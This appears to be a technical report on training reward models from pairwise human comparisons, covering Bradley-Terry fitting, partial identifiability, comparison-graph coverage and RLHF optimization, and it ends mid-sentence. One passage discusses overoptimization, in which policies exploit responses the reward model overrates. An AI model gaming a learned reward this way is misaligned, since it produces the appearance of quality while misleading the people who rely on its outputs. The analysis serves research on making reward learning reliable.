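# Where a Reward Model Learned from Comparisons Can Be Trusted: Query Coverage and Extrapolation

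## How comparisons become a reward model, and where the model is then used

A reward model is a learned function that gives a behavior a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. The behavior may be a language model's written response or a trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions of a robot or game-playing program. Engineers use reward models when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. Nobody can score a tactful answer or a good backflip by counting, the way one can count a chess program's wins, but people can still compare two attempts and say which is better. A reward model is trained on many such judgments and can then score any new attempt without asking anyone.

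The problem is that raters see only a limited set of pairs, but in those further attempts the reward model scores behavior that no rater saw.

Training a system on such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to raise a reward, and the system that produces the behavior is called the policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern method to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. It has since spread to simulated control, games, robotics, image generation and language models. Most of this work fits the reward model separately from the policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note, as one benefit, that engineers can then evaluate the reward model on its own.

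### Triplets and segments

For a language model, each comparison gives a triplet of a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, longer answer. The triplet records that choice but not the reason, which could have been the correct name, the warning or the length. Distinguishing these explanations requires other triplets in which the name, the warning and the length vary separately.

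In control tasks, raters compare short clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. If they called two clips equally good, the label was split evenly between them. If they said they could not compare the clips, the pair was left out of the data. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment and scores a clip by adding these rewards. A rater's answer therefore constrains the clips' totals but does not show which moments produced them.

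To build a reward model for text, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, of which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096. The simplest final layer is a weighted sum of those features, and training finds the weights.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

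A comparison yields a choice and the model must yield a score, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the rater chooses either one is 50%. With a reward gap of 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

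Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the average, over all triplets, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Suppose the current model puts one response a point above the other. If the rater agreed, the loss is 0.31; if the rater chose the other response, it is 1.31. The pressure to change the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, here 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it any more.

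Real preferences need not follow this formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when they don't, training moves toward the Bradley-Terry model that best approximates the raters' actual choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the formula does hold and the model is flexible enough, their analysis guarantees the right probabilities with enough data. This guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data, because the loss contains no term for any other pair.

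The formula also uses rewards only through their difference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof: add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore fit a comparison as well as scores of 102 and 101. Scores have no natural zero, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to average zero for this reason. This ambiguity is the mildest case of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

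If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the reward gap between two responses is the same weighted sum of the differences in their features. Fitting a reward model then amounts to logistic regression (the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) on those differences. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair, it cancels out and its weight stays undetermined.

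### Training against the score, or selecting by it

The commonest use of a finished reward model is as the target of reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training usually starts from a reference policy, a version of the system that already follows instructions tolerably well, and includes a penalty for moving away from it. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

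$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which averages, over the responses the new policy $\pi$ produces, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If every response that the new policy gives is ten times as likely as it was under the reference, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where the number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

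For a fixed prompt this objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy reweights each response in the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. If nobody judged a rare response, a one-point error in its reward can therefore make it the most common one.

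The alternative is best-of-n selection, which uses the policy without further training. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ makes it more likely that the candidates include a really good response, but also that they include one the reward model overrates.

Both procedures move the output away from the behavior in the training pairs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may come to favor responses that were rare or missing in the pairs the raters compared. In control tasks, a simulated robot that has learned to run similarly reaches positions and speeds that no clip of a stumbling robot contained. In best-of-n selection, every candidate comes from the unchanged policy, but the user sees only the highest-scoring candidate in each batch. If 100 candidates are equally good and the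 reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 92% preference for the winner over a candidate scored without error, when the true figure is 50%.

According to Liu and colleagues, the error that matters is the one at the response that optimization selects, and optimization tends to select responses the model overrates. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure. If optimization is pushed far enough, the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving, which is called overoptimization.

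### Held-out accuracy and two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers usually test a reward model by setting some comparisons aside before training and measuring pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. The result depends on where the held-out pairs come from. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets. They tested every version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons that they had relabeled with a stronger reward model. The version trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82% accuracy, while the one trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues whose comparisons lean toward safety, reached 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy on responses from a policy that has since been optimized, because the test included none.

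A prediction of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. One is rater uncertainty, or noise, which arises when the responses are about equally good or raters disagree about them. Asking more people would only confirm the even split. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model has seen nothing like these responses and its near-equal scores are an accident of training. More comparisons would reduce it. The Bradley-Terry probability does not distinguish between the two, and it can also be 95% for a pair that the data do not cover.

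Modelers have several ways to represent the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% no matter how large the reward gap is. Other researchers multiply the gap by a reliability factor for each rater, so a gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 88% for a rater with factor 2 and 62% for one with factor 0.5. Neither method measures epistemic uncertainty or determines whose preferences the score should represent when careful raters want different things.

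### Three senses of coverage

Coverage is how well the comparisons constrain the reward on the behaviors that the reward model will later score. Epistemic uncertainty is high where coverage is poor. In practice, people use "coverage" for at least three properties of a dataset, and a dataset can have one without the others.

The most obvious kind of coverage is presence, which means that a behavior, or something close to it, appears in at least one comparison. Presence alone guarantees little. Suppose raters compared response A with B, and C with D, all for the same prompt. Every response is present, but if the model can score each one independently, adding ten points to both C and D fits the data exactly as well, so the data don't determine whether B is better than C.

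In a comparison graph, each response is a node and each judged pair is an edge. Here one edge connects A and B and another connects C and D, but nothing connects the two pairs. A single comparison between B and C would put all four scores on one scale, though a chain of noisy comparisons can still leave the relative scores of distant responses uncertain.

Reward models do not store a separate score for each response, however. They compute scores from features, which is why they can score new responses, so it also matters which features differ within the pairs. If the two responses in every pair of a large, fully linked dataset have the same length, length cancels from every comparison. When the model later scores a longer response, the score includes whatever weight on length training happened to leave. Variation in features can also make up for a missing link. If the reward is a weighted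 sum of known features, and the A–B and C–D pairs, together with many others like them, determine every weight, then the model can rank B against C although nobody compared them. Successful extrapolation depends on structure of this kind, and on the assumed structure being correct.

### Preference models beside checkers and rubrics

Laboratories in 2026 rarely rely on preference reward models alone. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from the check. For open-ended work, laboratories also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of a large language model, describes a system that uses automatic checkers for logic and code, a rubric-based judge for research reports, and a preference-trained reward model for tasks without a verifiable answer.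 That reward model is *generative*, meaning that it is a language model that reasons about the responses before judging them. Its training still uses pairwise preferences and the same form of loss as above. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after the training on checkable tasks, aimed at instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops conventional scalar reward models. The policy itself acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Such systems can still learn from comparisons. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses only pairwise preferences in the reinforcement learning that trains both its rubric writer and its judge. With a grader trained this way, as with an ordinary reward model, we still have to ask what the comparisons covered.

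To answer that question, this report first covers what an unlimited supply of comparisons could determine, then how to measure what a particular set of them covers. Next, it covers estimates of the model's uncertainty about unjudged behavior, which guide the choice of further queries, either from an existing pool or constructed to show behavior that has not yet occurred. It then covers tests on unjudged behavior, first in control and robotics and then in language models. It ends with optimization and the fresh comparisons needed as the policy changes.

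## Working out what the comparisons can determine

In the earlier example of four responses, raters compared only A with B and C with D. Suppose that, after enough judgments for the rates to settle, they prefer A to B and C to D 73% of the time each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both reward gaps equal 1. The rewards (1, 0, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 1, 0) for A, B, C and D both fit these rates perfectly. But the first set predicts that raters would choose C over A 98% of the time, while the second predicts that they would choose A over C 98% of the time. More comparisons of the same two pairs would only confirm the two gaps, which are the same in both sets.

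A trained model will still rank A against C. If it stores a separate score for each response, plain gradient descent raises the preferred response by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one, so the average score of each compared pair stays at its starting value. If all four scores start at zero, training ends with A, B, C and D at (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), a tie between A and C. If A and B start at 0.5 and C and D at 4.5, it ends at (1, 0, 5, 4), with C above A. In a neural network the responses share weights, so the ranking of A against C depends on the architecture as well as the starting weights.

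### What a comparison of B and C adds

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) shows that if the comparison graph falls into separate pieces, no amount of data can rank two items in different pieces. Comparing B with C joins the pieces here. If ten raters compare them and eight prefer C, the best-fitting gap is $\log(8/2) \approx 1.39$. With B fixed at zero, the four rewards become (1, 0, 1.39, 0.39), and the model gives A a 40% chance of beating C. Ten answers make this a rough estimate, but more would improve it, and unlimited answers would determine all four rewards up to a shared constant.

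One rater's answer would not be enough. If the only answer about B and C favors C, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap is best. Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) proved that best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores exist and are unique up to a constant exactly when, however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. There must be a path along the arrows from any response to any other. In the chain A–B–C–D, this requires at least one win in each direction for each of the three neighboring pairs.

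With unlimited answers, any connected graph meets the condition, because under Bradley-Terry even a poor response wins occasionally. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that the chance of failure shrinks to zero as the number of answers per pair grows. It shrinks more slowly when the gaps between scores are large. Ten raters will be unanimous about 4% of the time when the gap is 1 and 83% of the time when it is 4. With a gap of 4, the chance of unanimity falls below 5% only after about 165 answers. Engineers can keep the scores finite by capping them or penalizing large ones, but the size of the gap then reflects the cap or the penalty.

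Language-model data hardly ever meet the classical condition. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the items are usually unique prompt-response pairs, so most appear in only one comparison and the graph splits into small, disconnected pieces. Only shared features link these pieces, and the paper concludes that a reward model can meaningfully compare only items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

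### A test for whether the ambiguity matters

An undetermined reward is not always a problem. If the model will only ever choose between A and B, the rewards of C and D don't matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general test.

They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data that $R$ would generate in unlimited supply. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no learning algorithm can distinguish the two rewards from that source. Sorting all reward functions into groups with the same output gives what they call the invariance partition of $f$. A use of the reward is a second function, $g$, such as the function that returns the best policy under $R$. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data when

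$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

Training may then arrive at any reward function in the right group, and the outcome will still be correct.

For the four responses with only the A–B and C–D comparisons, $f$ returns the two gaps. Choosing the better of A and B passes the test, since every reward function in a group gives the same choice. Choosing the best of all four fails, because (1, 0, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 1, 0) are in the same group, but C is best under the first and A is best under the second.

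Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove the ambiguity without a further assumption, but a second data source can reduce it if its ambiguity differs in kind. For example, comparisons of B and C alone don't constrain the rewards of A and D, but combined with the original comparisons they leave only the shared constant undetermined.

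### Two ways to change a reward without changing the best behavior

In control tasks, the ambiguity takes less obvious forms. Skalse and colleagues use the standard model of a sequential task, the Markov decision process, in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability. Each transition earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount rate $\gamma$ below 1.

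*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with $\Phi$ equal to zero wherever the task ends. Consider a robot that can reach its goal through a hall or by a shortcut. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
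|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hall to goal | 10 | 5 |
| Start to goal by the shortcut | 7 | 7 |

The route through the hall returns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the original reward and $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$ under the shaped one, while the shortcut returns 7 under both. A rater who compares complete journeys from the start will therefore give the same answers whichever reward they hold. Their answers about single steps will depend on the reward, because the step from hall to goal earns more than the shortcut under the original reward (10 to 7) but less under the shaped one (5 to 7).

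*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a robot that takes a step on a slippery floor is equally likely to stay upright or fall. One reward function gives 4 for staying upright and 0 for falling, and another does the reverse. Both make a step worth 2 on average, so if the robot gets 1 for standing still, it should take the step under either function.

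### What comparisons of trajectories leave free

What the raters see determines how much of this ambiguity remains. Skalse and colleagues distinguish clips, which can start in any state and have any length, from complete trajectories, which start in one of the task's initial states and never end. The table gives their theorems, which assume unlimited answers about every possible clip or trajectory. "$k$-initial" shaping means potential shaping in which $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ at every initial state.

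| What the rater judges | Form of the answers | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Single complete trajectories | The exact return | Shaping with $k = 0$; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Pairs of clips | Choices with Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards on impossible transitions |
| Pairs of complete trajectories | Choices with Bradley-Terry noise | $k$-initial shaping; rewards on unreachable transitions |
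| Pairs of clips | Choices without noise | At least positive scaling and rewards on impossible transitions; at most zero-preserving monotonic changes and rewards on impossible transitions |
| Pairs of complete trajectories | Choices without noise | At least $k$-initial shaping, positive scaling and rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Pairs of lotteries over complete trajectories | Choices by expected return | $k$-initial shaping; positive scaling; rewards on unreachable transitions |

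A transition is impossible if the action can never lead to that next state, for example because a robot would have to pass through a wall. It is unreachable if no possible trajectory from an initial state includes it. The reward on such transitions can take any value without changing the answers. A zero-preserving monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards on individual transitions and keeps zero at zero, but may change the differences between them. For noiseless choices between clips, the ambiguity lies between the two limits at a point that depends on the environment, and each limit is reached in some environments. For noiseless choices between complete trajectories, the theorem gives only a minimum amount of ambiguity.

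Noisy choices between clips look remarkably informative, since they fix the reward of every possible transition exactly, without even an unknown constant. The proof shows where the information comes from. Compare a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If raters choose the step with probability $P$, its reward must be

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $\beta$, here a known number, sets how consistently raters follow the returns. With $\beta = 1$, a step that wins 88% of the time has a reward of 2. No actual study asks people to compare a step with nothing. Christiano and colleagues showed pairs of short clips, and when both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward cancels out. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on clip length to later work, so their theorem describes the most that this kind of data could provide.

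Noise in the raters' answers makes the rates informative. Without it, raters reveal only which total is larger. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the risky action is better, with an average of 0.5. If winning is worth 9, the safe action is better, because the risky one averages −0.5. A noiseless rater ranks the outcomes win, safe, lose in both cases. With Bradley-Terry noise and $\beta = 1$, raters would choose "safe" over "win" once in about 60,000 answers if winning is worth 11, and once in about 8,100 if it is worth 9. That difference is detectable with unlimited data but too small to detect in any realistic dataset.

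### Moving the reward to a new environment

A reward learned in one environment is often used in another, for instance when engineers train a robot in simulation and then deploy it in the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove a negative result for any data source that cannot detect S′-redistribution. Whatever expected rewards we assign to the states and actions whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old data and gives exactly those values in the new environment.

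Two reward functions that favor the same behavior can disagree after a tiny change in the environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of an agent on a slippery grid, where a move to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. They construct two reward functions that both favor going right on this grid. Without slipping, one still rewards going right, but the other rewards going left. They study learning from a demonstrator's policy, which does not reveal how much the demonstrator values each outcome of an action.

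Clip comparisons avoid this failure because the rater sees which outcome occurred. In the earlier example, comparing a robot that stays upright with one that falls distinguishes the two reward functions. If the new floor is drier and the robot stays upright 90% of the time, a step is worth 3.6 under the correct function but 0.4 under the other, which is less than the value of standing still. Comparisons that fit the Bradley-Terry model and include both outcomes would have ruled out the second function.

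The free rewards on impossible transitions are still a danger because those transitions can become possible. If someone opens a door in the simulated wall, the robot can make a transition that no clip could have shown, and the learned reward for that transition can have any value. The same is true of a state that was unreachable in training.

Comparisons of complete trajectories carry a further risk if the discount rate changes. With $\gamma$ lowered from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the hall route returns 6 under the original reward and 7.5 under the shaped one, while the shortcut still returns 7. The two functions ranked all complete journeys the same way before the change, but now they rank these two routes differently.

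A modeler can exclude S′-redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and action. This helps if the raters' true reward has that form. If they instead care whether the robot falls, which depends on the next state, the restricted model learns 2, the average value of a step on the slippery floor, and assigns the same value to a step on the dry floor.

### Whether raters judge totals or decisions

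The results for pairs of clips assume that raters compare the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They describe one clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

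They propose that raters respond to *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterward. A clip of optimal decisions has zero regret even if it ends badly by chance. The probability of preferring one clip to another is the sigmoid of the second clip's regret minus the first's.

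Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about every pair of equal-length clips determine which policies are optimal. The regret model is identifiable with or without noise in the answers. The summed-reward model can be unidentifiable when raters make no errors, when episodes can end after different numbers of steps, or when clips have only one step and the discount rate is unknown.

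When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit, so the best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns 1 and the best policy is never to leave. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between clips with the same number of steps, because the added amounts cancel. Skalse and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only because it allows clips of different lengths.

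To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught 50 subjects a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from them. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward, where guessing gives 0.69. Both models led to near-optimal policies given enough preferences, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The researchers had collected one batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without it. However, the subjects had learned the true payoffs in dollars before they compared anything, and the game was deterministic. The regret model requires raters who can recognize a good decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

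The regret model also loses information about the reward, because regret depends on the reward only through $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and S′-redistribution leaves both unchanged. If raters judge decisions by regret, their answers cannot distinguish the reward for staying upright from the reward for falling, and Skalse and colleagues' negative theorem about new environments applies in full. Judgments of regret determine the best policy in the training environment, but judgments of total reward give more information about which outcomes people value. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) accepts that regret has the better identifiability properties, and also examines which guarantees hold despite the remaining ambiguity.

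Comparisons determine even less about the reward if raters do not attend fully to what they compare. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ as $\beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$, where $v$ is the reward a careful rater would assign, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention given to the pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency to pick one of the two regardless of merit. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. With full attention and no default, A is better by 1. But the log-odds would be the same if B were better by 1 and the default favored A by 2, perhaps because A is longer. The paper proves that for any reward, some set of defaults makes it fit the data perfectly. Collecting more answers or using a larger network does not help unless someone can restrict the defaults or measure attention separately.

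### What training recovers when Bradley-Terry is false

Real answers may fit none of these formulas, so Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead. The conditional preference distribution of Pukdee and colleagues is the rate at which raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ among the comparisons of those two responses:

$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{n_{y \succ y'}}{n_{y \succ y'} + n_{y' \succ y}},$$

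where $n_{y \succ y'}$ is the share of all triplets that have prompt $x$ and record a preference for $y$ over $y'$. If 70 raters preferred A and 30 preferred B, the value is 0.7. If nobody compared the two, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the data contain no preference for training to recover.

The Bradley-Terry training loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\}) \sim \tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

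$C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the reward model, and $\tilde P$ is how often each pair appears, regardless of which response won. The divergence measures the mismatch between the raters' actual preference rate and the predicted one. The average includes only pairs in $\tilde P$. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers the raters' rates only for those pairs, and only if some reward function in the model's family can reproduce them.

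If no model can match the actual preferences, training settles on the one with the smallest average mismatch, called the *KL projection* of those preferences. Since $\tilde P$ weights the average, the choice of pairs affects the result even with unlimited data. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time, as can happen when people in a group weigh several qualities differently. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If C and A appear together only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fitted model predicts that raters prefer A to C 81% of the time. If nobody compares C and A, the prediction rises to 88%, although raters actually prefer A to C only 27% of the time.

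Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the same projection. As the number of triplets rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target for both sets. The average error in predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones.

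The way a dataset was created can indicate in advance that a Bradley-Terry model may not fit its preferences. If the process draws the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt, some Bradley-Terry model represents the preferences exactly, and its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability among the preferred responses and its probability among the rejected ones. Datasets in which someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one violate this condition, although dependent pairs can still produce Bradley-Terry preferences.

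### How much of the ambiguity is harmless

Someone who only wants good behavior may not need to know the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, noisy comparisons of either clips or complete trajectories are sufficient to compute an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity in learning from certain noisy demonstrators "unproblematic", provided the environment and discount rate stay the same and the assumed model of the demonstrator is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that RLHF can produce useful policies even though comparisons identify only reward differences, and only where the data cover them.

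Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine a constant added to all of that prompt's scores, and whether this matters depends on how the reward is used. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the best response nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It does change which responses are kept if an engineer discards every response that scores below 3, whatever the prompt. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. But in training with a KL penalty, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so a reward known only up to scale does not determine the resulting policy.

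But the reassuring theorems assume answers about every possible clip or trajectory. In the first example, two well-studied pairs had no link between them, so the best response was undetermined even with a fixed setting and unlimited answers. Language-model data have such gaps almost everywhere, and optimization favors responses that nobody compared. The ambiguity is then harmless only if the known preferences extend to the new responses through shared features. The comparisons alone cannot confirm this, since a spurious feature may accompany success in every clip of a robot task. With real features and finite data, the comparisons can also be partly connected, and Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity degree measures how much.

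## Measuring what a set of comparisons covers

If a set of comparisons covers the test responses well, any two reward functions that agree on the compared pairs must also nearly agree on those responses. Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the connectivity degree. Computing it requires the frequency $\tilde P$ with which raters saw each pair, a test distribution $Q$ over the prompts and responses that the model will score, and the class $\mathcal H$ of reward functions that training can produce:

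$$\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}(P,Q;\mathcal H)=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

$\Delta f$ is the reward gap $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$. The numerator is the average squared difference between the gaps $f$ and $g$ give the training pairs. The denominator measures their disagreement on test responses as the variance of $f-g$ within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this variance, and comparisons cannot determine that constant. The infimum (the lowest value the ratio can approach) corresponds to the worst case, where two reward functions differ widely on the test responses but the training pairs barely distinguish them.

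In the earlier example with four responses, only A–B and C–D are compared. The rewards (1, 0, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 1, 0) give identical gaps on both pairs, so the numerator is zero. If the model will score all four responses equally often, the difference between the two reward functions has a variance of 16. The connectivity degree is therefore 0/16, or zero, as it always is when the reward is only partially identifiable in this way.

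### Separate scores and the comparison graph

When the model stores a separate score for each of $m$ responses to one prompt, and $Q$ weights them equally, the connectivity degree depends only on the comparison graph. Give each edge a weight equal to the share of comparisons spent on that pair. The graph's Laplacian $L$ is the matrix for which

$$\theta^\top L\,\theta=\sum_{i<j}\tilde P_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)^2$$

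for any list of scores $\theta$. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every score changes no gap. The second smallest, $\lambda_2(L)$, is the Fiedler value, which is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces. Pukdee and colleagues prove that $\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}=m\,\lambda_2(L)$. For four responses, this gives:

| Comparisons | Fiedler value | Connectivity degree |
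|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D only | 0 | 0 |
| 500 of A–B, 40 of B–C, 500 of C–D | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D equally often | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| A with each of the others equally often | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| All six pairs equally often | 0.67 | 2.67 |

An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the weak link in the second row. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) measures error in two ways. When each pair is weighted by how often raters compared it, the squared error scales with the number of items divided by the number of comparisons, whatever the shape of the graph. When every item's score counts equally, the upper bound on the error also has the Fiedler value in the denominator. Held-out comparisons drawn like the training pairs measure the first kind of error, and in the second row only 4% of them would involve B and C.

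The Fiedler value is a single number for the whole graph, so it can be low even when a particular pair is well measured. *Effective resistance* measures each pair separately by treating every comparison as a one-ohm resistor joining two responses. In the second row, the 500 parallel resistors between A and B have a combined resistance of 0.002 ohms, while the route from A to D has 0.002 + 0.025 + 0.002 = 0.029 ohms. If the responses are about equally good, the standard error of a fitted gap is roughly twice the square root of the effective resistance, or 0.09 for A and B and 0.34 for A and D.

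Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that, once raters have compared each linked pair often enough, the overall relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give a bound for every pair at once. If the true rewards span a limited range and the graph is connected well enough, then with high probability

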